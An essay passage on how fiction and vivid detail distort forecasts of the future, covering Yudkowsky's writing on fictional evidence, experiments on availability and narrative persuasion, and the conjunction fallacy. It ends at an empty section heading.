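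Another reader asked Yudkowsky whether he still recommended science fiction as training for thinking about the future. He replied that people who never read any tend to imagine the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks. Since they haven't come across a hundred different futures, they dismiss anything stranger and end up reinventing bad science fiction. Reading science fiction may well help in this way, but only if the reader meets many different futures, and a single film that everybody has seen may have the opposite effect. Yudkowsky thinks the most damaging effect of borrowing from fiction is that people stop using their own imaginations. He mentions a student in Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* who couldn't write about the town of Bozeman because she was trying to recall things she had heard about it instead of looking for herself.

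Reading many stories about a subject may not teach a forecaster much about it. A commenter who had collected stories about technologies for enhancing intelligence was surprised by how few useful ideas they contained about what enhancement would do. He also thought that people overrate science fiction because they remember its successful predictions, such as Arthur C. Clarke's geostationary satellites, and forget its failures, such as space pirates who navigate by slide rule.

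### Fiction as thought experiment

Philosophers and physicists, including Einstein, often reason from imaginary cases without being accused of generalizing from fictional evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in *The Uses of Fiction* (2010), argues that imagination has uses beyond fiction and is "integral to our painful progress in separating fiction from fact". He thinks fiction may be a by-product of these other uses and may also sharpen the skills they need. Some philosophers go further and treat writing speculative fiction as a special way of arguing, in which the writer doesn't have to justify her starting points.

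That feature also means a thought experiment can show what follows from certain premises, but not that the premises are true. It has to let the reader check each step. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described doing this with Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. People risk harm whenever they go rock climbing, eat ice cream or have a baby, so a robot that followed the rule literally would have to lock everyone in padded cells. This reasoning doesn't depend on what happens in Asimov's plots, so starting from fiction doesn't weaken it.

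A commenter on *Making History Available* argued that if a novelist can work out an idea in great detail, this is some evidence that the idea isn't self-contradictory and doesn't need a wildly implausible assumption. The commenter thought this evidence was weak and that people usually overestimate it. That is probably right, because a skilled novelist can also keep readers from noticing a contradiction, as many time-travel stories do.

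Fiction may be more useful for moral questions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Moral Truth in Fiction* allowed that stories could be an indispensable part of a moral argument for people who lack first-hand experience of what is at stake. But the commenter also complained about a Yudkowsky story with two alternative endings. One took up two instalments and was full of clever turns, while the other was a single dull instalment in which everyone found humanity's future horrible. To the commenter, this felt like a blatant statement of which future the author didn't want. A reader who prefers the better-written ending may have learned more about the author's opinion than about the two futures.

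All this leaves a practical question about when a serious writer should mention fiction. A commenter on the essay asked whether an article on AI could cite *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel in which an AI's moral programming breaks down in conditions its designer hadn't foreseen, purely as one way it could happen. The commenter who had lectured on berserkers proposed a rule with three parts:

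1. The work says something directly relevant.
2. There is a valid reason to credit it.
3. The bias it introduces doesn't do too much damage to people's ability to think about the argument.

In his own paper on killing machines, he credited Saberhagen with the concept and moved on. The third condition is the hardest to apply. As he pointed out, a vivid example makes a problem clearer and also makes it seem more likely, and a writer can't easily tell how much her example has done of each.

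### The dispute over "On Fleshling Safety"

Yudkowsky himself has been accused of generalizing from fictional evidence. In his parable "On Fleshling Safety," two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, travel to a planet where Trapaucius has seen primitive humans making hand axes and bows. Trapaucius is sure these "fleshlings" can never be dangerous. They couldn't build a nuclear weapon, for instance, because their bodies don't produce enough energy to crank a centrifuge for enriching uranium. Klurl replies that they might find another source of power. The robots arrive to find modern human civilization. The parable is an allegory in which the humans represent AI, and Yudkowsky introduced it as nonfiction framed as a fictional dialogue.

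One reader called this cheating, since Klurl's guesses turn out to be right in remarkable detail only because the author and the audience already know human history. The reader's parody has a machine that prints random numbers. Twoicus fears that the next number will be 8,888,888,888. Oneicus gives increasingly silly reasons why it won't be, and Twoicus only points out that they are silly. Then the machine prints 8,888,888,888, which makes Twoicus look wise even though he never had any reason to expect that number.

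A defender answered that Klurl only says Trapaucius is too confident and shouldn't rule things out, and doesn't predict what they will find. The defender added that Klurl's examples aren't fictional evidence, because they are real. If Yudkowsky had invented them, readers could have objected that such things might be impossible.

The critic replied that a story can be made of things that really exist and still be fictional evidence, as when someone in a story prays and then wins the lottery, which is fictional evidence for prayer. The defender agreed about the lottery, because most people who pray don't win. He would accept a story in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table, because that is roughly how such classes turn out. On this view, a story's fairness depends on how often things really happen that way, and two people can disagree about its fairness only because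 they disagree about the world. He conceded that the match between Klurl's examples and the planet was very coincidental, and that some readers might wrongly conclude that such things are easy to predict.

The defence works for claims of impossibility. Trapaucius's argument about centrifuges implies that creatures with human bodies can't enrich uranium, but humans have done it. That one real case refutes his argument, and would do so equally well in an essay without robots. But it can't show how likely the danger was when the robots set out. As another reader pointed out, if someone seeded many planets like Earth with simple life, very few of them might produce a technological civilization. Anyone who finishes the parable believing that Klurl's fears were likely to come true, and not just possible, got that belief from the plot.

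## How fiction changes what people believe and expect

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both assume that stories change how likely people think events are. If stories had no such effect, writers' preference for drama would not distort forecasts. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption since the 1970s, though mostly with causes of death, election results and everyday facts, and rarely with distant futures.

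Experiments on fiction's influence measure different kinds of change. A story can make a reader accept a false fact, approve of something she used to dislike, or raise her estimate of how probable an event is. One change can happen without the others. For example, someone might leave a film about mind uploading convinced that uploading would be wonderful but think it no more likely than before. Good-story bias concerns probability estimates, so studies of factual beliefs and attitudes provide only indirect evidence about it.

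### News coverage and causes of death

People often judge how likely something is by how easily instances come to mind, a habit psychologists call availability. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* gives the example of English words of three or more letters. R is more common as the third letter than as the first, but most people guess the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to recall. If films make robot wars easy to recall, availability could make such wars seem likely.

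In the classic study, *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. People thought accidents killed about as many as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many, and they ranked homicide above diabetes. The newspaper the researchers checked had a similar slant. It reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide was 23% less common. In a 1979 companion article, Combs and Slovic tallied the deaths reported in two newspapers. According to Yudkowsky, people's errors correlated with the papers' selective reporting at .85 and .89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

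These correlations are very high, but they don't show that the newspapers caused the errors. Reporters and readers may both find a murder more memorable than a death from diabetes, in which case people might have overestimated murders even if they hadn't read newspapers.

The finding has also replicated badly. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data from 74 people together with two later datasets he had helped collect, from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He ranked the causes of death by true frequency, media coverage and people's estimates, then checked whether dramatic causes ranked too high in the last two. Media coverage was clearly slanted in all three datasets, raising dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones by an average of roughly ten places in a list of 41. In people's estimates the gap was only about one place, and its margin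 of error included zero.

The 1978 data alone show the famous bias, with a likelihood ratio of about 8 in its favour. Across all three datasets, the ratio is about 7 in favour of no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes. Several other datasets that recorded only people's estimates mostly agree with the combined result. This result is especially relevant to fiction because the Swiss participants counted deaths they remembered from films and novels as well as from the news.

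Pachur also found that he could predict people's estimates from the number of deaths from each cause that they could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. He suggests that people keep track of where their examples come from and give less weight to those from the media. If so, they already do some of what Bostrom recommends.

His analysis has limits. Using ranks can hide errors that are large but leave the order unchanged, and the data are averages over whole groups, so some individuals may have followed the media closely. He also had to decide which causes count as dramatic, and his list includes several cancers. (When he used drama ratings from 250 other people instead, he reached the same conclusion.)

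The implications for forecasts of the future are less clear. Someone estimating deaths from heart disease can think of a relative who died of it. Nobody has comparable experience of digital minds, so a person who distrusts films about them has no better sample to use. She could decide that she doesn't know, or she could rely on the films anyway. The replications give no reason to expect one response over the other, and they leave good-story bias more plausible for unprecedented events than for familiar ones.

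Newspapers still favor dramatic causes of death. The Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* describes a study by Calvin Isch in which homicide and terrorism received more news coverage than chronic diseases, which cause 70% of American deaths. But given Pachur's analysis, slanted coverage alone doesn't show that readers' beliefs are slanted.

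Availability can also make people underestimate a danger. Yudkowsky cites research finding that people who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. He infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has experienced it. A film about extinction would supply an example, and might make a viewer's estimate more accurate, though for a bad reason. Whether fiction makes forecasts worse therefore depends partly on how inaccurate they already were.

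### Imagining an outcome

It is hard to separate cause from effect in studies of newspapers, because nobody assigns people to read a particular paper for years. Researchers can more easily ask people to imagine an event and then check whether they think it is more likely.

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a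 better win-loss record.

The mixed result for football is puzzling, because if the students had come to expect a good season, they should have expected more wins too. A bowl invitation may be easier to picture than a win-loss record, which would fit Carroll's availability explanation, or one of the two results may have been a fluke.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined outcome, and they gave the same estimates as those who only imagined it. He concluded that an outcome can seem more likely just because it is easier to imagine, even if nobody has explained its cause. That would matter for films, which often show a future society without saying how it came about.

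Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) tested the idea outside the laboratory. They told some homeowners in Arizona about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. The difference in behavior is large, but it is weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because imagining an evening of films at home may simply have made people want the service more.

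Imagining an event doesn't always make it seem more likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Students who imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver. They apparently took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they wouldn't catch it.

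This is close to Bostrom's worry about futures that nobody makes films about. If the result carries over to such futures, a person may find it hard to picture a slow, confusing decline with no central figures, and wrongly conclude that it is improbable. A robot war, which she has already seen in some detail, would be easier to picture and might seem more probable as a result. But the effect may not be the same size, because a disease that a student might catch next month is very different from a future society.

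De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, note that in several studies people who repeatedly imagined a future event came to believe it was more likely. Their own experiment found the opposite for imagined changes to past events. Participants recalled real events from their lives and made up other ways those events could have gone. The next day they imagined each alternative again, either once or four times. With repetition, the alternatives became easier to imagine and more detailed but seemed less plausible.

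A simple version of the availability theory can't explain this, because ease and plausibility moved in opposite directions. One possibility is that people who dwell on how things might have gone keep remembering what really happened. Viewers of a film about the future have no such fact to remember until the film's date has passed. If so, *The Terminator* should have become less persuasive on 30 August 1997, the day after the series' fictional nuclear war, but nobody seems to have tested this.

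Recent results are narrower. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, asked people to list personal goals and then gave some of them imagination exercises. Afterwards, participants with many depressive symptoms felt more control over their goals, even when the exercise had nothing to do with those goals. So vividly imagining the goal can't be the whole explanation. A general lift in mood or confidence might explain the change.

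In all these experiments, the researchers told people to imagine something. A novelist does much of the imagining for the reader, who also knows that the story is invented. The experiments show that imagining an event can make people judge it more likely, but they don't show how large the effect of reading a novel would be.

### Learning false facts from stories

Another group of psychologists gave people fiction to read and tested what they believed afterwards. Most of them used the same short story, "The Kidnapping", in which the parents and friends of a student named Brad stage his kidnapping by a radical group. The characters make claims about the real world, some true and some false. One person might read that most forms of mental illness are contagious, and another that they aren't.

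*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes earlier research on how fiction affects beliefs. Gerrig and Prentice (1991) found that readers took longer to judge whether a statement was true if the story had contained a false version of it. Later experiments asked people how far they agreed with such statements, and found that the story had changed their answers.

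Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) thought they had found a limit on the effect. Students read a story set either at their own university or at another one, and only those who read about the other university accepted the story's false claims. People might check claims more carefully when they know the setting and care about it. If so, stories set in a society of digital minds should be among the most persuasive, because no reader knows that setting firsthand.

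The inference that unfamiliar settings make fiction more persuasive now looks doubtful. Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999) ran three exact replications. In all of them, readers again became more willing to accept what the characters said, but it made no difference which university the story was set in.

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) found that people who had read false facts in stories later gave some of them as answers to general-knowledge questions. Shortly after reading, they could usually tell which facts had come from a story, but a week later they were worse at it. Some also believed they had known the false facts before the experiment.

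The person in Yudkowsky's essay who brings up *The Terminator* knows where her idea comes from, so she can discount it if someone objects. Someone who feels sure that artificial minds resent their makers, but has forgotten seeing this in films, may be harder to correct.

But the false statements in "The Kidnapping" differ from the plot of a science fiction film because they are about the real world. Brad's friends make claims about tooth brushing and mental illness, and novelists usually get such things right, so picking up facts from dialogue normally works. Readers have much less reason to infer from the plot how common kidnappings are, and these experiments didn't test whether they do.

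A science fiction story can contain both kinds of material. If a character remarks that copied minds always go mad within a year, a reader might absorb this in the same way as the claim about mental illness, especially when the character is a scientist and nothing in the plot depends on the remark. The studies of false facts give more reason to worry about such background remarks than about the climax.

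### Absorption and delay

General theories of persuasion predict that a belief acquired from a novel will fade. According to these theories, an opinion lasts when people have thought hard about the arguments for it, but a reader who wants to know whether a character survives won't stop to evaluate a remark about exercise. The reader can also reject the remark because it comes from a novel.

A rival theory says that readers who are absorbed in a story, or "transported" into it, don't stop to disbelieve it. Green and Brock (2000) developed a questionnaire to measure this absorption. They gave people a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who reported being more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, for instance that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Calling the story fact or fiction made no clear difference.

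The last result supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that knowing a story is invented does little to stop it from influencing people. The result about absorption is harder to interpret because people weren't randomly assigned to be absorbed. Someone who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more gripping.

Appel and Richter tested the two theories against each other by adding a delay. They translated "The Kidnapping" into German, moved the setting to Heidelberg and added a love story, because readers in a pilot study hadn't found it very literary. The new version was 19 pages long and contained eight true and eight false claims. Of the 81 participants, 58 read this version and 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale straight away, and the other half did so about two weeks later.

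The false claims shifted readers' beliefs away from the truth by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks, compared with people who had read the other story. The true claims had no reliable effect, probably because most people already believed them. At first, readers were less sure of their answers about the false claims than about the true ones, but this difference was gone after two weeks. Appel and Richter conclude that the influence of fiction grows with time as readers forget the source but remember the content.

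There is good evidence that the story influenced readers, but much weaker evidence that its influence grew. The increase from 0.34 to 0.61 comes from comparing two different groups of 29 people. Judging from the published standard errors, the difference of 0.27 has a standard error of about 0.18, so chance could easily produce it. The analysis reaches statistical significance because it compares the false claims with the true ones, and agreement with the true ones happened to rise slightly in the delayed group. The experiment does show that the effect doesn't vanish in two weeks, which is already a problem for the theories that predicted it would fade.

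Participants who said they enjoyed hard thinking were also no less affected by the false claims than the others. This suggests that intelligent, reflective people are not immune to what they read in novels, although with 58 readers the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

Appel and Richter also describe a study that comes closer to estimates of frequency. Gibson and Zillmann (1994) gave people true statistics about what happens in carjackings, along with descriptions of particular incidents. Despite the statistics, the incidents distorted people's picture of carjacking, and did so more after a week than immediately after reading. These were news reports, however, so readers had good reason to treat each incident as real.

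### How large the effects are

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, combined the results of many experiments on stories and persuasion. The average correlation between reading or seeing a story and holding beliefs that fit it was .17, based on 37 results from 7,376 people. For attitudes it was .19, based on 40 results from 7,132 people.

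A correlation of .17 means that a typical person who had been exposed to the story agreed with its message more than about 63% of the people who hadn't. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The effect is small, though real if the studies are sound, and journals' preference for positive results may have inflated it. The average also covers many stories written to persuade, including true ones about health, so it may not apply to a thriller written only to sell tickets.

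The size of the effect matters for Bostrom's argument. In the invented example earlier, a reader who treated fiction as a fair sample of the future put the chance of a dramatic ending at 92% when the right answer was 10%. The experiments don't suggest that fiction misleads people that much. Suppose people's estimates of the chance of a robot war typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points. An effect of the usual size would then raise the average estimate by about 5 points, which is enough to matter to an insurer or a government but far too little to turn a sceptic into a believer.

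One story is little exposure, however, compared with the hundreds of films a person may watch about machines that turn on their makers. The effects of those films could add up, or the tenth could add almost nothing to the first nine. The best evidence on long exposure comes from studies of whether people who watch more television violence are more afraid of becoming victims. They are, but only slightly. A 1999 review put the average correlation at about .09. Even that may overstate the influence of television, because frightened people may stay at home and watch more of it.

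Educational radio and television serials seem to do better. Producers in Africa, Asia and Latin America have used them to promote literacy, women's rights and protection against HIV. Appel and Richter cite data that suggest large and lasting effects, though the comparisons weren't fully randomized. The writers of these serials also want to change what people do. The stories present choices that audiences face in their own lives, whereas few viewers of a film about digital minds will have to make a decision about one.

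In four studies reported in *Fiction as Autobiography* (Yang, 2021), people rated scenes they remembered from fiction on the same scales as events from their own lives. The fictional scenes were less vivid and less important on average, but the ratings overlapped a lot, and Yang concludes that the two kinds of memory differ in degree, not in kind. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that the mind forms its categories from films much as it does from experience. But people don't necessarily treat a vivid memory of a film as evidence. Pachur's participants could remember plenty of deaths from the media and seem to have set them aside.

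### Killer robots and uploaded minds

Two studies come closer to the futures that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind. Both measured attitudes.

Young and Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans about fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons. This doesn't establish that the films caused the opposition, because respondents chose which films to watch. Those who chose these films may already have differed from other people in age, politics or interest in technology.

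Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) examined moral reactions to mind uploading in four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants read about a person who transfers his mind to another medium, such as a computer, and judged whether this was wrong. Those who knew more science fiction, or liked it more, approved more strongly. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared a lot about purity, condemned it more.

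The link with science fiction could run either way. Stories may make uploading feel familiar and so less repellent, or people who are comfortable with strange technologies may be drawn to science fiction. The researchers checked several other explanations, including personality and a taste for rational thinking, and the link remained. That makes it less likely that one of those traits produced the link, but it doesn't show whether the interest in science fiction or the comfort with uploading came first.

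In these surveys, science fiction fans were more hostile to autonomous weapons and friendlier to uploading, which counts against the idea that science fiction simply makes people afraid of technology. The pattern roughly fits the explanation that people absorb the attitudes of particular stories, since robot soldiers are usually villains and uploaded characters are often sympathetic. It would also appear if curious, somewhat anti-military people were more likely to watch science fiction in the first place.

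Neither result shows how probable participants think these technologies are. Someone might approve of uploading because she considers it impossible and sees no harm in it, or condemn it because she expects a company to offer it within her lifetime. So a forecaster can't tell from people's approval of uploading whether fiction has inflated their expectations of a society of uploads.

### Yudkowsky and priming

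Yudkowsky has another explanation of how a film could affect someone who knows that it is fiction. In his blog post *Priming and Contamination*, he argued that information can influence a judgement even if it is irrelevant or known to be false. He drew on experiments on priming, in which exposure to one idea makes related ideas come to mind more easily. If this is right, merely mentioning *The Terminator* could bias a conversation about AI.

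Priming has since gained a bad reputation, mostly because of experiments on behaviour. In the most famous one, from 1996, students who had worked with words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor afterwards. Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated it with 120 participants and automatic timing, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, the slowing appeared only when the experimenters expected it. The Many Labs project of 2014 tried to replicate 13 psychological effects with more than 6,000 participants. The failures included two priming effects, one involving the American flag and the other pictures of money.

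Most of what Yudkowsky relied on has replicated better. Many laboratories have found that people recognize a word slightly faster after seeing a related one. He also cited anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered. Many Labs reproduced this effect very clearly. It occurs even when the number is obviously useless.

But these sturdier effects don't fully support his claim about films. Word priming lasts for seconds and changes reaction times by a fraction of a second, which doesn't show that it can change what a person believes about the next century. Anchoring does change estimates, but it starts from a number, and *The Terminator* doesn't include a probability. A journalist who asks "Is there a 90% chance that AI will destroy us?" may well anchor the answer. Asking whether the future will be like *The Terminator* might also anchor it, if the listener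 takes the film as a vivid example of a 100% chance, but this is speculation.

His argument doesn't depend on priming. The studies of "The Kidnapping" show directly that people accept some false claims from a story they know is fiction. They support his suspicion better than research on slow walking does, though they don't show exactly how it happens.

### Can people correct for it?

Bostrom recommends that people deliberately lower their estimates of dramatic futures, but the evidence on whether they can do this is discouraging. Lichtenstein and colleagues told some participants about the biases in judging causes of death and asked them to avoid these biases, but this didn't help. Yudkowsky describes a similar failure with hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should have foreseen a flood. Of those who didn't know that the flood had happened, 24% said yes, compared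 with 57% of those who knew and 56% of those who knew but were told not to let it influence them.

These failures seem to conflict with Pachur's suggestion that people discount media examples without being asked. People may be able to ignore a source they can identify but unable to undo an influence they don't notice. Appel and Richter propose an experiment that reminds readers a claim came from a story just before they rate it. The reminder may make the delayed effect disappear. If so, it would be an easy remedy, and the result would suggest that asking "where did I get this idea?" works better than subtracting a fixed amount from every exciting forecast.

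### A direct test

None of these experiments directly tests good-story bias in long-range forecasts. Some, such as Carroll's, measured probability estimates but used no fiction, while others used fiction but measured factual beliefs or attitudes. Applying their results to such forecasts means assuming that a story about a future society affects probability estimates in the same way as an imagined election or a false remark about exercise.

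A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to read several stories about digital minds. One group's stories would feature a violent uprising, and the other's would feature a dull wage settlement. Weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, everyone would estimate the probability of each outcome. If the effect were as large as the average in Braddock and Dillard, the researchers would need about 130 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, more than four times the number in each of Appel and Richter's groups.

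The stories would have to be equally well written and detailed, since extra detail alone can make an outcome seem more likely. A harder problem is that nearly everyone in the experiment would already have seen films about rebellious machines. If those films had shaped their expectations years ago, another story about an uprising might change nothing, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that fiction couldn't influence them.

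## Why added detail makes a future seem more likely

Describing a future in detail can make it seem too likely, even to people who have never seen a film about it. Suppose one person predicts that humans and digital minds will go to war. Another predicts that a company will forbid its emulations to stop working, that the emulations will revolt, and that humans and digital minds will go to war. Many readers will find the second prediction easier to believe because it explains how the war starts. But it can't be more probable than the first, because the first comes true whenever the second does, and also if the war starts for another reason.

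The general principle is the conjunction rule:

probability of A and B ≤ probability of B

The sign ≤ means "is no greater than". The rule holds for any two events, whether or not one influences the other. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

### Linda, Mr. P. and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

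Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how well each description fits what they know about Linda and report that as a probability. "Bank teller" fits her badly, and adding "feminist" improves the fit. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Training in statistics also helped, but in one version of the problem, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

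Their experiments on motives are closer to storytelling. Students read about Mr. P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked how likely a police investigation was to find various things. One was that he had killed an employee, and half the students also read that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Without the motive, 23% thought the killing more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict. With it, 50% did, even though the version without a motive also covers killing for revenge or in self-defence. The motives that tend to have this effect are much like those a screenwriter would want. The researchers found that they explain the act, seem fairly likely in themselves and wouldn't have come to mind immediately.

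In July 1982 they tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high guesses from dominating the average.)

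The ratio of 3.4 understates how inconsistent the forecasters' estimates are. If only half of all possible breaks involved an invasion, the group that gave 0.47% to an invasion and a break together should have given 0.94% to a break of any kind, nearly seven times the other group's figure.

Other pairs of questions produced smaller gaps. Forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Students put the probability of a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the probability of a California earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1%.

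Tversky and Kahneman say that judging likelihood by fit generally favours "outcomes that make good stories", and give the invasion of Poland as an example. This is a second way for good stories to distort forecasts. A single sentence was enough to sway the analysts in Istanbul, whereas Bostrom's explanation requires an audience that has absorbed many dramatic stories.

### Detailed threats and detailed reassurances

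In his 2008 chapter on global risks, Yudkowsky argues that the conjunction fallacy can misdirect spending as well as belief. He describes a 1993 study of business students about to travel to Bangkok. On average, one group was willing to pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance for the flight home, a second $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the whole trip, flights included. He suggests that people might similarly pay more for diplomacy to stop China starting a nanotechnological war than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from anyone. He also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the American government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

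Detail can also reassure people too much. Yudkowsky imagines someone arguing that nanotechnological war is no threat because a UN commission will develop the technology first and stop it spreading until there is a shield against every possible attack. The argument also assumes that this protection will last indefinitely. If any part of this fails, the danger returns. So people who have learned to distrust vivid predictions of disaster should be just as careful with vivid accounts of how it will be avoided.

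In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) advises people to be alarmed by the word "and", and to ask how anyone could know each detail. If a futurist predicts that China will break an arms-control agreement, for example, they should ask why the prediction names China. He once talked to a man who was impressed by a theory that universes replicate through black holes, and have evolved so that advanced civilizations make those black holes. Yudkowsky pointed out that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than for this particular one. The man had been counting support for one claim as support for the whole theory. Someone could make the same mistake about digital minds by treating evidence that engineers can scan a brain as evidence that the resulting emulation would rebel.

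### Long chains and many alternatives

A forecast about digital minds can easily involve eight steps. For example, brain scans become precise enough, models of brain cells become accurate, computers become cheap, people volunteer for scanning, governments allow it, companies copy the best workers, the copies replace most human workers, and wages collapse. Suppose each step has an 80% chance and none affects any other. Then:

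chance of all eight = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 17%

Each step is likely, but the forecast as a whole will probably fail. A reader who checks the steps one at a time and agrees with each may not notice this.

According to Yudkowsky, people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10% likely, will happen. If the events are independent, the correct probabilities are 48% and 52%. He thinks human extinction resembles the second case, because any of several dangers could cause it, including one that nobody has foreseen. But a list of alternatives makes, in his words, "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy". Robyn Dawes noticed that lawyers also avoid telling a jury that one thing or another could have happened, although such a claim is more probable than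 a single connected story.

### Unpacking an event

People generally judge an event more probable when its description lists specific ways it could happen, which is called the unpacking effect. For example, they tend to give "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death from an accident", although both descriptions cover exactly the same cases. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities.

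Adding a detail with "and" narrows a prediction, whereas unpacking it lists the ways it could come true. A prediction that emulations will revolt because of their working hours excludes revolts for any other reason. Extending it with "or because their owners threaten to delete them, or for any other reason" makes it cover every revolt, so its true probability is the same as that of a revolt. A reader who raises her estimate after reading the list may therefore be correcting an earlier oversight or overreacting to possibilities she had already taken into account, and she can't tell which from the size of the increase.

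Tversky and Koehler tested whether the researchers' choice of examples gave participants a hint. They asked each participant to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates still added up to more than 100%, although the digit could hardly be a hint.

*Support Theory* also reports that people judge an outcome less likely when its alternative is broken into specific cases. A forecaster can therefore greatly influence the comparison by choosing which outcome to describe in detail. If she describes five kinds of revolt and groups everything else as "peaceful coexistence", revolt will seem more likely than if she had described one kind of revolt and five kinds of peace. Revolts are more useful to storytellers, so readers have probably seen detailed revolts set against a vague peace more often than the reverse.

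The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar problem in experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, an exercise meant to open their minds. As they imagined how each future might come about, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The more flexible thinkers usually made better forecasts, but they were more susceptible to this error, perhaps because they could see how almost anything might happen.

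A forecaster can detect this error by adding up her estimates. If she has given three mutually exclusive futures 60%, 50% and 40%, the total is 150%, and dividing each by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. This makes her estimates consistent but not necessarily accurate. If she found the first future easiest to imagine, 40% may still be too high.

### What people take the question to mean

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig argue that people who choose the feminist bank teller may be sensibly answering a different question, because "probable" can also mean something like "plausible". If the word has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, whatever she is like. Participants may reasonably assume that the researchers included the description for a reason, and so choose a meaning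 that makes it relevant.

This probably explains part of the result. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would bet on, without mentioning probability, the share who chose the feminist bank teller fell to 56%. But it doesn't explain everything. In another experiment, 125 students could win $25 by choosing a sequence that later appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most (65%) preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't appear without it. The choice didn't involve the words "probable" or "and". The forecasters in Istanbul also gave their answers as percentages, which makes it less likely that they were judging plausibility instead of probability.

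Gigerenzer's second objection, as Collins describes it in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is that many such biases disappear if researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had found that a similar change reduced the error but did not eliminate it. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, and 65% gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 belonged to each group, only 25% made this mistake. A forecaster could similarly imagine 1,000 possible futures and count the ones with a revolt, then the ones with a revolt over working hours. This may not work as well for a unique event as for a survey.

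Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) found conjunction errors in people's predictions about physical scenes, so the fallacy isn't confined to judgments about stereotyped people like Linda.

### Loosemore's objections

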